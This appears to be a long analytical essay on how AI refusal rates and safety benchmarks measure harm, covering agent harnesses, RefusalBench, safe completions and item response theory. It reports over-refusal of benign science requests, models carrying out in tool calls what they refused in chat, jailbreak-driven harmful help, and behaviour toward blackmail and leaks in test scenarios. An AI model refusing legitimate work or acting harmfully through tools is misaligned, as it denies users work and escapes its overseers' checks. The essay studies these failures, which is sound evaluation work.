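Recent models fail less often, so a missing refusal matters more, but its meaning still varies. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) compared four OpenAI models with and without agent harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools and lets it work in several steps. They sent each system 50 harmful chemistry requests, three times each, without trying to trick it. A keyword detector counted explicit refusals, and judge models decided whether each response was harmful.

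The last column of this table is b from the equation above, calculated from their figures on the assumption that no recorded refusal was harmful:

| System | Refused | Harmful | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna alone | 46.0% | 2.7% | 5% |
| GPT-6-Luna with DrugAgent | 8.7% | 1.3% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 98.7% | 1.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 with CACTUS | 82.0% | 1.3% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 with ChemToolAgent | 84.0% | 15.3% | 96% |
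| GPT-5.2 with DrugAgent | 18.7% | 50.0% | 61% |

When the researchers put GPT-6-Luna in the DrugAgent harness, refusals fell from 46.0% to 8.7% and harmful responses fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. The drop in harmful responses was only from four to two out of 150, so it could easily be chance. The more solid result is that harmful responses did not increase even though there were 56 fewer refusals. With GPT-5.2, the same harness had the effect most people would expect: refusals fell sharply and half of the responses were harmful.

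GPT-5.2's results with CACTUS and ChemToolAgent are perhaps the hardest to reconcile with relying on refusal rates. The two systems refused almost equally often, but one gave two harmful responses and the other gave 23.

Lee and colleagues do not know what the remaining responses contained. Some may have been incomplete or chemically wrong, and no chemist checked the ones the judges called harmful. Lee and colleagues warn that technical mistakes are unlikely to keep people safe for long as models improve.

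### Hedged answers and safe partial answers

Responses that combine a warning with some help are especially hard to classify. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models protein-design tasks, some of which involved dangerous pathogens or toxins. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 17.0% of the riskiest prompts and partly complied with 64.3%. Nine of the 18 frontier models refused fewer than half of these prompts and partly complied with at least a tenth. These nine models gave 540 partial answers in total, and the judges found an explicit safety concern in 175 of them.

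Nobody has yet assessed how much these answers would help an attacker. Weidener and colleagues note that they could range from a full protocol with a disclaimer to a redirection towards harmless information. Both count as non-refusals in a refusal rate, although the protocol is a serious failure and the redirection may be exactly what the developer wanted.

OpenAI has wanted more answers of the second kind since 2025. Before that, it trained its models to either comply fully or refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about pyrotechnics. OpenAI's o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise and refused when it sounded slightly more suspicious. One of the two responses was wrong, depending on whether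 the information was dangerous.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose between three kinds of response. The model answers harmless requests directly. When the policy restricts a subject without forbidding it, the model gives what OpenAI calls a safe completion, which provides general information without operational detail. When even a partial answer would be unsafe, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives. OpenAI also changed its policy on help with wrongdoing, which had depended on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions, to depend on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm.

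The later stage of training used the reward

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. With invented scores, a complete but dangerous answer earns 1.0 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.1, and a useful general answer 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.6. A product does allow some trading between the two. A more detailed answer with a minor violation might earn 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and beat the safe one. OpenAI presents the policy as a strict limit, but the reward enforces it strictly only if graders mark small violations down heavily enough.

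To test the method, OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training. Outside reviewers, who did not see the company's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. But on openly malicious requests about wrongdoing, the safe-completion model scored slightly lower for safety in OpenAI's automated grading.

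GPT-5's unsafe responses to biology prompts were also rated less severe. A grading model judged the harm to be moderate or high in 14.7% of them, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 and o3 differ in much besides their safety training, and OpenAI was testing its own method, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A refusal rate would not have shown the improvement because it doesn't measure severity.

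Some later work keeps firm refusals but tries to make them more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to add explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests a model refuses. Refusal counts for such models can be interpreted roughly as before, whereas a falling refusal rate in a model trained to give safe completions may be a sign that the training worked.

### Other wordings and tools

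Wording alone can greatly change a refusal rate. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) rewrote 647 harmful requests without changing their intent, and one model answered 12 of them in their bluntest form and 340 in their most indirect. A developer's instructions to a model can also change the rate. When Weidener and colleagues varied these instructions on a subset of their prompts, the refusal rates of three models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon shifted by 27 to 87 percentage points, while those of the two Anthropic models they tried shifted by at most seven.

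Several papers from the autumn of 2026 examine whether refusals in conversation carry over to tool use. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) describes an experiment by Cartagena and Teixeira, who posed harmful requests both in plain chat and with tools available. Models often made unsafe tool calls for requests they had refused in chat. The paper's own experiment uses 2,304 prompts and 20 forbidden actions, and it measures failures to carry refusals over separately from low refusal rates in text. It also finds that text refusals do not reliably carry over.

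*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models it studied, when given tools, retained substantial information about whether a request was harmful. However, they applied a different threshold for refusing, and small disturbances affected their refusals more easily. This is evidence against explaining the change in refusals as a failure to recognise harmful requests. Much of the change appeared as soon as a model had a tool available, before anyone told it to take an action.

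Training models to refuse harmful requests in text sometimes also reduces their harmful tool calls. In a small pilot, *Before Retrieval Begins* trained models on 80 harmful requests paired with plain refusals and 80 ordinary requests paired with normal answers, none involving tools. In three cases, the models then made fewer harmful tool calls and still handled harmless requests properly. Others stopped using tools even for harmless requests, or produced repeated fragments of tool calls. The link between refusing in words and refusing to act therefore varies by model, so evaluators have to test it for each one.

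Lee and colleagues also tested the science agents with an automated attack that adapts to a system's earlier replies. GPT-5.5 gave harmful help with 2% of the requests on its own, but with between 38% and 60% in the five harnesses. A refusal test of the model alone would have been poor evidence about any of these agents.

### Harmless prompts as a control

A test that contains only dangerous prompts cannot distinguish a model that recognises danger from one that refuses everything. Zhang, Xu and colleagues showed this with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. When they disguised the text, the four models they tested refused between 91% and 99% of the harmful requests, so all four looked safe. But one also refused 99% of the harmless requests, while another refused only 30% of them.

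The model that refused 99% of both did not do so mainly because of the disguise. When the researchers left the text in plain English and only added a notice that it was encoded, the model's refusals of harmless requests rose from 10% to 83%. It seems to have been reacting more to the notice than to the request.

RefusalBench applies the same kind of control to biology. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set describe the same protein-design task but with different targets: a human protein (benign), a protein from a fairly dangerous pathogen (borderline), or a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms (dual-use). They gave each model all 141 prompts five times, and three judge models classified the responses.

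Overall refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. To see whether the models were refusing the right prompts, the researchers used Youden's J, a measure of how well a test separates two groups:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused.

A model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign one has a J of 1. A model that refuses everything has a J of 1 − 1 = 0. So does a model that refuses nothing, or one that refuses 60% of prompts at random, since 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Here are six of the 19 models:

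| Model | Overall refusal | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100.0% | 0.667 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 |

Kimi K2.6 refused the most, but it refused benign prompts almost as often as dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate and first by J. Claude Opus 4.7's overall refusal rate was about 16 percentage points higher than Opus 4.6's, almost entirely because it refused more benign requests. Opus 4.6 had already refused every dual-use prompt, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on those.

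These figures describe each company's service, not only its model. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy, and Weidener and colleagues think that filters outside the model may account for many of them. Whether a refusal comes from a filter or the model makes no difference to a user, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the model itself learned.

### What J leaves out

J depends on dividing prompts correctly into safe and dangerous. RefusalBench divides them mainly by official lists of organisms and a database's label for toxins, and nobody judged how much harm an answer could do. One dual-use prompt asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which someone might want in order to neutralise or detect the toxin. RefusalBench says that its dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research context. Some refusals that J counts as correct are therefore probably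 over-refusals.

Suppose half of the dual-use prompts are legitimate research questions that a good model should answer. A model that refuses only the other half, and no benign prompts, has a J of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, well below Grok's. A crude filter that blocks every prompt naming a listed organism or toxin has a J of 1. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot establish whether refusals of the borderline and dual-use prompts were warranted.

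They also wrote 15 prompts that any careful model should refuse because they explicitly aim to increase a harmful property and have no defensive purpose. When they recalculated J with these in place of the dual-use prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rose from 0.132 to 0.922, and from eighth place to second. GPT-5.4 Mini fell from 0.379 to 0.064. The researchers prefer the original version because its matched prompts are harder to tell apart. The second version seems better for claims about harm, since its prompts are more clearly dangerous. However, 15 prompts are very few, and a model might be reacting to their blunt wording.

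J also weights the two error rates equally. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 30.3 percentage points more of the benign prompts than Grok did, but it also refused all the dual-use prompts, while Grok failed to refuse 18.3% of them. If dangerous and harmless requests were equally common, Opus would do less damage overall as long as failing to refuse a dangerous request was more than about 1.7 times (30.3 / 18.3) as bad as refusing a harmless one. If only one request in 10,000 were dangerous, it would have to be about 16,600 times as bad. Both ratios are plausible for biological weapons, so J alone cannot show which model is safer to offer.

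J also has the other problems of refusal counts. A model that answers benign prompts fully and gives safe partial answers to dangerous ones has a J of 0, the same as a model that refuses everything. A model that answers benign prompts fully and declines dangerous requests in words while carrying them out with a tool can have a J of 1. The definition of a refusal is also unsettled. RefusalBench defines refusals in its methods section as direct refusals and empty or irrelevant responses, but its results count direct refusals and responses that deflect or narrow the task. GPT-5.4 Mini's refusal rate on dual-use prompts is 31.0% by the first definition and 42.1% by the second.

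The RefusalBench researchers all work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, a company that builds AI for science and would benefit if models refused less. They have published the main prompts and their code, so others can check the counts. Their conflict of interest matters more in how they chose which refusals to count as false alarms.

### Claims that a refusal rate can support

Some claims are about refusals themselves. OpenAI's revised policy still requires its models to refuse when a user clearly expresses an intent to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. To find out whether a model follows that rule, evaluators should count refusals on a fair sample of such requests. StrongREJECT's objection does not apply here, because the rule requires a refusal whether or not the answer would help an attacker.

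The small number of prompts still limits the claim. Seven models refused all 15 clearly dangerous RefusalBench prompts on all five tries, and Weidener and colleagues give a 95% interval of 95.1% to 100% for each model's refusal rate. The interval treats each model's 75 responses as independent, but five tries at one prompt provide little information about other prompts. If we count each prompt once, the lower limit drops to about 80%.

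A refusal rate on harmless prompts is also the right measure of whether a model will do legitimate work. In an automated research project, one refusal can block every later step. If a model has a one-in-three chance of refusing each harmless step, independent of the others, it will get through only about 13% of five-step projects without a refusal.

Refusals can also be better evidence about future models than harmful responses are. In the DrugAgent harness, GPT-6-Luna rarely gave harmful help, but it also rarely refused to try. If the next version is better at chemistry and no more likely to refuse, it could give harmful help much more often. A model that refuses because it recognises the danger has a safeguard that does not depend on it being bad at the task.

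A developer who wants to claim compliance with a whole policy has to test the model on more than dangerous prompts. OpenAI's policy also specifies which requests a model should answer and how fully. The test therefore has to include requests that the policy allows and requests that call for a partial answer, because a model that refused all of these would violate the policy.

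## Whether different tests of the same harm agree

A developer can test whether a model helps fraudsters by counting refusals, or by having a judge model rate how useful each reply would be to a fraudster. If both tests measure the same thing, they should rank models in much the same order. Psychologists call this agreement convergent validity. A fraud test should also rank models differently from tests of other properties, which is called discriminant validity. If it ranks them just as a mathematics exam does, it is probably measuring something broader than willingness to help with fraud.

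In 2026, several research teams checked whether safety benchmarks for the same harm agree. Tests of concrete harms such as fraud agreed fairly well, but tests of privacy hardly agreed at all. The scoring method often affected the results more than the harm being tested did.

### Separating the harm from the test

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats every test as a combination of the trait the tester wants to measure and a method that affects the scores in its own way. For example, a judge model might mark down any long reply, whether the subject is fraud or privacy. With only one trait or one method, nobody can tell the two influences apart. Campbell and Fiske therefore measure several traits by several methods and put all the correlations in one table.

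In this invented example, benchmarks A and B each score a large group of models separately on fraud and privacy. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Fraud, A | Privacy, A | Fraud, B | Privacy, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, A | (0.80) | | | |
| Privacy, A | 0.48 | (0.74) | | |
| Fraud, B | 0.64 | 0.20 | (0.80) | |
| Privacy, B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.48 | (0.74) |

The two benchmarks' scores for the same harm correlate at 0.64 for fraud and 0.25 for privacy. Campbell and Fiske require this correlation to be well above zero and to exceed both the correlation between different harms on different benchmarks (0.20) and the correlation between different harms on the same benchmark (0.48). Their fourth requirement, that the correlations between harms follow the same pattern throughout the table, matters only with three or more harms.

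The fraud scores meet these requirements, but the privacy scores do not. A model's privacy score on benchmark A predicts its fraud score on A better than it predicts its privacy score on B. Rerunning benchmark A would not reveal the problem, because its privacy scores are fairly repeatable. Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between methods that are as different as possible.

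The numbers in the table come from a simple model. The tendency to help with the harm accounts for 64% of the variance in fraud scores and 25% in privacy scores, the benchmark's own features account for 16% and 49%, and the rest is noise. If the two tendencies correlate at 0.50, the correlation between fraud and privacy scores on one benchmark is

0.50 × √(0.64 × 0.25) + √(0.16 × 0.49) = 0.20 + 0.28 = 0.48,

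so more than half of it comes from the shared benchmark.

A test can also fail by agreeing too well with a test of something else. Campbell and Fiske give the example of a test of social intelligence that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Its parts on memory, comprehension and vocabulary correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. They correlated at 0.31, 0.48 and 0.47 with the matching parts of a test of general mental alertness, so there was little reason to think social intelligence was a separate ability.

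### One set of responses, five scorers

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell took five benchmarks that all draw their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies. They used every benchmark's scorer on every benchmark's prompts, which made 25 combinations, and tested 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that same answer. These were the results for the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions:

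| Scorer | What it counts as unsafe | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any kind of answer | 0.97 |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | about 0.45 |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | about 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | A serious violation of usage policy | about 0.29 |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 0.12 |

Anyone who read only the first or the last figure would come away with a very different idea of how dangerous these models were.

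Across all the combinations, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 0.155 when the scorer changed and 0.099 when the prompts changed. But the scorer mattered more for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive. The experiment also could not show which part of a scorer, such as its judge model or its rubric, was responsible.

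The prompts affected how much the scorers disagreed. They disagreed most about responses to HarmEval's prompts, which its designers had selected for high toxicity using an automatic filter (an average standard deviation of 0.197). They disagreed least about responses to StrongREJECT's prompts, which call for specific, checkable facts (0.107).

A harsh scorer doesn't distort a comparison if it is equally harsh on every model. To check this, Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the models under each combination, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it failed nearly everything. The top and bottom of the ranking hardly changed. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two models with their refusal training removed were always among the four least safe. In the middle, one model that its makers had adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions. Buyers are most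 likely to need a benchmark for models in the middle, since few people would need one to reject a model with its refusal training removed.

### Agreement on each kind of harm

Khan and Hadfield-Menell then compared the benchmarks one harm at a time. The first column of numbers in this table is the average correlation between different benchmarks' rankings for the same harm. The second is the average correlation between the rankings for that harm and for the other harms within one benchmark.

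| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
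| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only the first four harms pass, meaning that their first number is higher. With 13 models, a correlation near 0.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so the four that passed don't really differ from the three that narrowly failed. The gaps of 0.33 to 0.40 for the last three harms are much harder to explain by chance.

Even for fraud, the evidence that the benchmarks agree is stronger than the evidence that they measure something specific to fraud. The correlation between different harms is 0.813, so models willing to help with fraud tend to help with other harms too. The benchmarks may agree about fraud mainly because they all measure this general willingness, and including models with no refusal training probably strengthened the effect.

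When Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which the scorers disagreed most, they found many borderline cases. One type of prompt asks how surveillance cameras can be used to obtain private information. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others require details that someone could act on. The researchers had also matched the harms by their labels, and "privacy" may cover different things in two benchmarks. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that either benchmark is bad at measuring what its designers intended, but it does mean that a claim about privacy based on one benchmark may not hold on another.

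Small groups of models can also show strong correlations by chance. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, where a model labels records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, and AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Among the first seven models they tested, those better at recognising safe records on R-Judge tended to be less safe on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. This apparent trade-off disappeared among 18 models, where the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

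In a larger comparison, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found the same general pattern as Khan and Hadfield-Menell. They tested 53 models and used 48 benchmarks in their main analysis. Benchmarks of a single ability, such as reasoning, usually agreed with one another, but benchmarks of refusal or social bias often did not, and some pairs were negatively correlated.

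Sharing a score format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than sharing a property did, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When Desai and colleagues classified formats only by whether a benchmark used a judge model, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and sharing a property no longer predicted agreement. In tests of bias, scores for race and gender on one benchmark agreed better than scores for gender on two benchmarks, the same pattern as the privacy scores in the invented table.

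Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. A safety property may be a composite, like the Apgar score doctors give newborn babies, which combines five signs that need not correlate. This is a fair defence of a benchmark whose designers explain which parts they included, but it is less help to a reader who has only a score labelled "bias".

### Multiple-choice and open questions

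In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The format changed scores by roughly 5 to 20 percentage points. The models avoided sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) 33.7% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 53.3% of the time on open-ended ones. Moving from multiple choice to open-ended questions also raised scores on a test of truthfulness, from 79.3% to 85.0%, and on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 94.3% to 99.2%. It lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge included for comparison, from 85.4% to 76.2%.

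These gaps come partly from the grading, since a program read the multiple-choice answers and a judge model graded the open ones. The cause makes little difference, though, to someone comparing published scores. Of the five models, GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best on multiple choice, with 57.1% to Claude Opus 4.6's 42.1%, but Opus did best on open questions, with 75.0% to GPT-5.2's 60.0%.

Gringras's main experiment tested six models on four benchmarks, both alone and in three agent harnesses. From these results Gringras calculated a generalisability coefficient, G, which extends the idea of reliability. Classical reliability concerns repeating a test or replacing its items. G estimates how well the models' relative positions would hold up if evaluators replaced the benchmarks and harnesses with others of the same general kind:

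G = M / (M + B/b + H/h + R/(b × h)).

M is the variance in the models' overall safety. B is the variance from some models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks, H is the same for harnesses, and R is the remaining variance. b is the number of benchmarks and h is the number of harnesses. Adding more of either reduces the error.

If M is 1, B is 12 and the other terms are negligible, four benchmarks give a G of 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, and twelve give 1/(1 + 1), or 0.50. Gringras's estimates are close to these. G was 0.251 for the actual experiment (which counts the bare model as a fourth harness). By that estimate, only about a quarter of the variance in the models' average scores reflects differences that would carry over to other tests. The projected G for twelve benchmarks and eight harnesses was 0.51.

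However, the 95% interval for G is wide, from 0.000 to 0.879, because only five models had complete results. Without the sycophancy benchmark, the estimate rises to 0.58, so the data can't show that an overall safety score is unreliable. But, as Gringras concludes, they give no good reason to rely on one for a release decision. The four benchmarks also measure different properties: bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and the ability to refuse the right requests. A low G would therefore be an argument against averaging their scores, but not against using each benchmark for its own purpose.

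### Safety scores and general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) raised the best-known doubt about discriminant validity in AI safety in *Safetywashing*. They scored the capabilities of 26 chat models using the weighted combination of 12 ordinary benchmarks that best captured the differences between the models. They then compared the models' ranks on this score with their ranks on safety benchmarks.

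Two benchmarks of alignment with human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, correlated with capability at 0.787 and 0.621. Ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so these two looked much like further capability tests. According to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanied Ren and colleagues' paper, about half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Ren and colleagues warned that a company could train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress in safety, which they called safetywashing.

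Later tests support the warning for some benchmarks but not as a general rule. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability rankings than to one another, though not always positively. BBQ's accuracy score, for example, correlated better with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. One BBQ question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Yet the accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

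Wang and colleagues found that the relation between general knowledge and safety depends on the kind of safety. Among about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, scores on tests of general knowledge correlated at 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, but at only 0.08 with safety under jailbreaks. Their correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44, so the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse in those scenarios. When the researchers roughly doubled the number of models, the correlation for jailbreaks became 0.34 and the one for blackmail and leaks became −0.16, though these changes could be due to chance.

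The relation also depends on how evaluators combine the verdicts. On R-Judge, MMLU scores correlated at 0.71 with a model's average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but at only 0.16 with its accuracy on the safe ones. A program that labelled every record unsafe would get 0.690 on R-Judge's official metric, higher than five of the 21 models scored.

A safety test can correlate with capability and still be sound, because a real safety property may improve as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer accidents but are also more dangerous when misused. An agent that understands what a command will do is less likely to delete someone's files by mistake, so a good test of accidental damage should correlate with capability.

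What evaluators can check is whether a test adds anything to a capability score. Suppose that a safety test correlates with capability at 0.80, and that a model's record of accident-free work correlates with capability at 0.70. If the test correlates with that record at 0.60, the correlation that remains after adjusting for capability is

(0.60 − 0.80 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.80²) × (1 − 0.70²)) ≈ 0.09.

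The test then adds almost no information to a capability score. If the test had correlated with the record at 0.75, the remaining correlation would be about 0.44, and the test would be well worth running.

The first test could still measure real safety if capability prevents the accidents. Someone choosing a model to run may not care why it has fewer accidents. But a company that offers the score as evidence that its safety research works needs the second kind of test, because a more capable model would have scored higher on the first without that research.

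After Wang and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores still correlated at 0.72 with safety on a separate jailbreak test (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). Both tests are about helping with harmful requests, so this correlation is evidence of convergent validity for that property. AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only 0.13.

### Errors that tests share

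Two tests can agree because they are wrong in the same way. Suppose 20% of the variance in each test's scores comes from the target property, 60% from an error that both tests share, and 20% from separate noise. The tests will correlate with each other at 0.80, but each will correlate with the target at only √0.20, or about 0.45. Averaging the two tests raises the correlation with the target only to about 0.47, because the shared error remains.

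Tests that use the same judge model can share its errors. Three of the five scorers in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment used GPT-4o-mini. If it mistakes polite refusals for help, all three may make the same mistake. Researchers can check for this by changing the judge. When Wang and colleagues replaced AgentHarm's usual scores with refusal rates from a Gemini judge, the correlation between the two tests fell only from 0.72 to 0.67, so it did not depend much on both tests using OpenAI models as graders.

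Changing the judge does not fix errors in a test's design. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, and StrongREJECT's scoring, which the jailbreak test used, gives useless answers a low harm score. Both tests would give a good safety score to a model that was willing to do harm but bad at it. Adjusting for general knowledge removes only part of this problem, since a knowledgeable model can still be bad at using tools.

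Tests can also miss the same failure. All five of Khan and Hadfield-Menell's benchmarks score written replies, so they could all rate a model as safe even if it refuses a request in writing but carries it out with a tool.

Campbell and Fiske recognised that methods are seldom fully independent. They thought testers could usually hope to show only that two measures of a trait have something in common beyond what their methods share. That is easier to show when the methods have different weaknesses. For fraud, evaluators could compare a chat benchmark scored by a judge model with a task in which the tested model has tools and a program checks whether any money moved.

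## Whether one safety score measures one property

Even when two benchmarks rank models alike, each of them adds up results on hundreds of different prompts, and the total may mix several tendencies. HarmBench, for example, has 100 prompts that ask for copyrighted text and about 300 other harmful requests, such as ones for help with hacking or chemical weapons. Suppose two models get these results, where passing an item means declining the request:

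| | Copyright items passed (of 100) | Other items passed (of 298) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 177 | 267 |
| Model B | 10 | 257 | 267 |

Both models score 67% (267 out of 398). But Model A declines 59% of the requests unrelated to copyright, while Model B declines 86%. Someone worried about chemical weapons would much prefer Model B, and a company worried about lawsuits from publishers might prefer Model A.

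A total score loses little information when every item depends on the same trait. *Item Response Theory* (2021) explains that a test-taker with more of that trait should do better on every item. Two models with equal totals should also do about equally well on any large part of the test. Models A and B do not fit this pattern, so a single trait cannot explain their results.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

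Item response theory is a family of statistical models that give the chance that a particular test-taker will pass a particular item. Psychologists developed it for human exams, and AI researchers apply it by treating language models as the test-takers and prompts as the items. In a refusal test, "ability" just means the tendency to decline harmful requests. A widely used version, the two-parameter logistic model, has this formula:

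chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, which is the same for every item. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which the chance of passing is 50%. On a refusal test, a difficult item is a harmful request that only the strictest models decline. The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of passing rises as ability increases near b.

If an item has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2, a model with an ability of 0 passes it 27% of the time and a model with an ability of 1 passes it 73% of the time. With a discrimination of only 0.5, those chances would be 44% and 56%, and a pass would be weak evidence of which model was stricter. Researchers start with only a grid of passes and failures, and use software to find the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit it.

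The formula also shows exactly when a plain total is enough. Suppose every item has a discrimination of 1, which gives a simpler version called the Rasch model. For two items with difficulties b₁ and b₂,

chance of passing only the first / chance of passing only the second = e^(b₂ − b₁).

The ability cancels out, so if we know that a model passed exactly one of the two items, learning which one tells us nothing more about its ability. The same holds for longer tests, so the total score contains all the information about ability that is in the responses. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab derives this theorem and discusses what it means for AI benchmarks.

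When some items discriminate more sharply than others, a pass on those items should count for more. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that item discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each of eight safety benchmarks. A plain total would therefore weight the items badly even if each benchmark measured a single trait.

### More than one dimension

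The formula can also include several abilities. With two, it becomes

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d))).

Each model now has two abilities, each item has a discrimination for each ability, and d is how easy the item is overall. Suppose the copyright items depend only on θ₂ and the others only on θ₁, each with a discrimination of 1 on the ability it depends on, and d is 0 for every item. Model A's abilities are then 0.38 on ordinary harmful requests (θ₁) and 2.20 on copyright (θ₂), and Model B's are 1.84 and −2.20.

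To decide whether to include the second ability, researchers compare how well each version of the formula predicts the results, often using log-loss. Log-loss is the average, over all responses, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the formula gave to what actually happened. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.69.

The Rasch model with one ability assigns Models A and B the same ability because their totals are equal, so it must give them the same chance of success on any given item. If all the items of each type are equally difficult, its best predictions are 50% for copyright items and 73% for the others, which give a log-loss of 0.61. With two abilities, the log-loss falls to 0.48. Adding abilities nearly always improves the fit to the responses used to estimate them, so a fair comparison has to use responses that the researchers held back.

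### The HarmBench audit

In October 2026, Stewart, Botter and colleagues published *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, an audit of HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages five benchmarks into one score. They examined whether any of the benchmarks measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four were plausible candidates, but on three of them (AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest) almost every model passed almost every item, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, separated the models well enough to analyse.

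Stewart and colleagues had results for 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. Two judge models had scored each response, and the researchers counted it as a pass only if both gave it full marks. They then held back a fifth of the responses, fitted various statistical models to the rest and predicted the missing ones. They repeated this with five random splits.

| Statistical model | Dimensions | Held-out log-loss |
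|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 |
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 |
| Three-parameter | 1 | 0.322 |
| Two-parameter, dimensions found by the software | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Two-parameter, one dimension per item type | 3 | 0.258 |
| Two-parameter, one dimension per kind of harm | 7 | 0.255 |

The three-parameter model adds a minimum chance of passing each item, however low the ability. It was the best of the one-dimensional models, with a log-loss of 0.322. HarmBench has three item types: 199 direct requests, 99 "contextual" requests set in a longer scenario, and the 100 copyright items. Using a separate dimension for each type reduced the log-loss to 0.258, which means the typical predicted chance of the actual result rose from about 72% to 77%. Seven dimensions, one for each kind of harm, predicted only slightly better and needed many more parameters.

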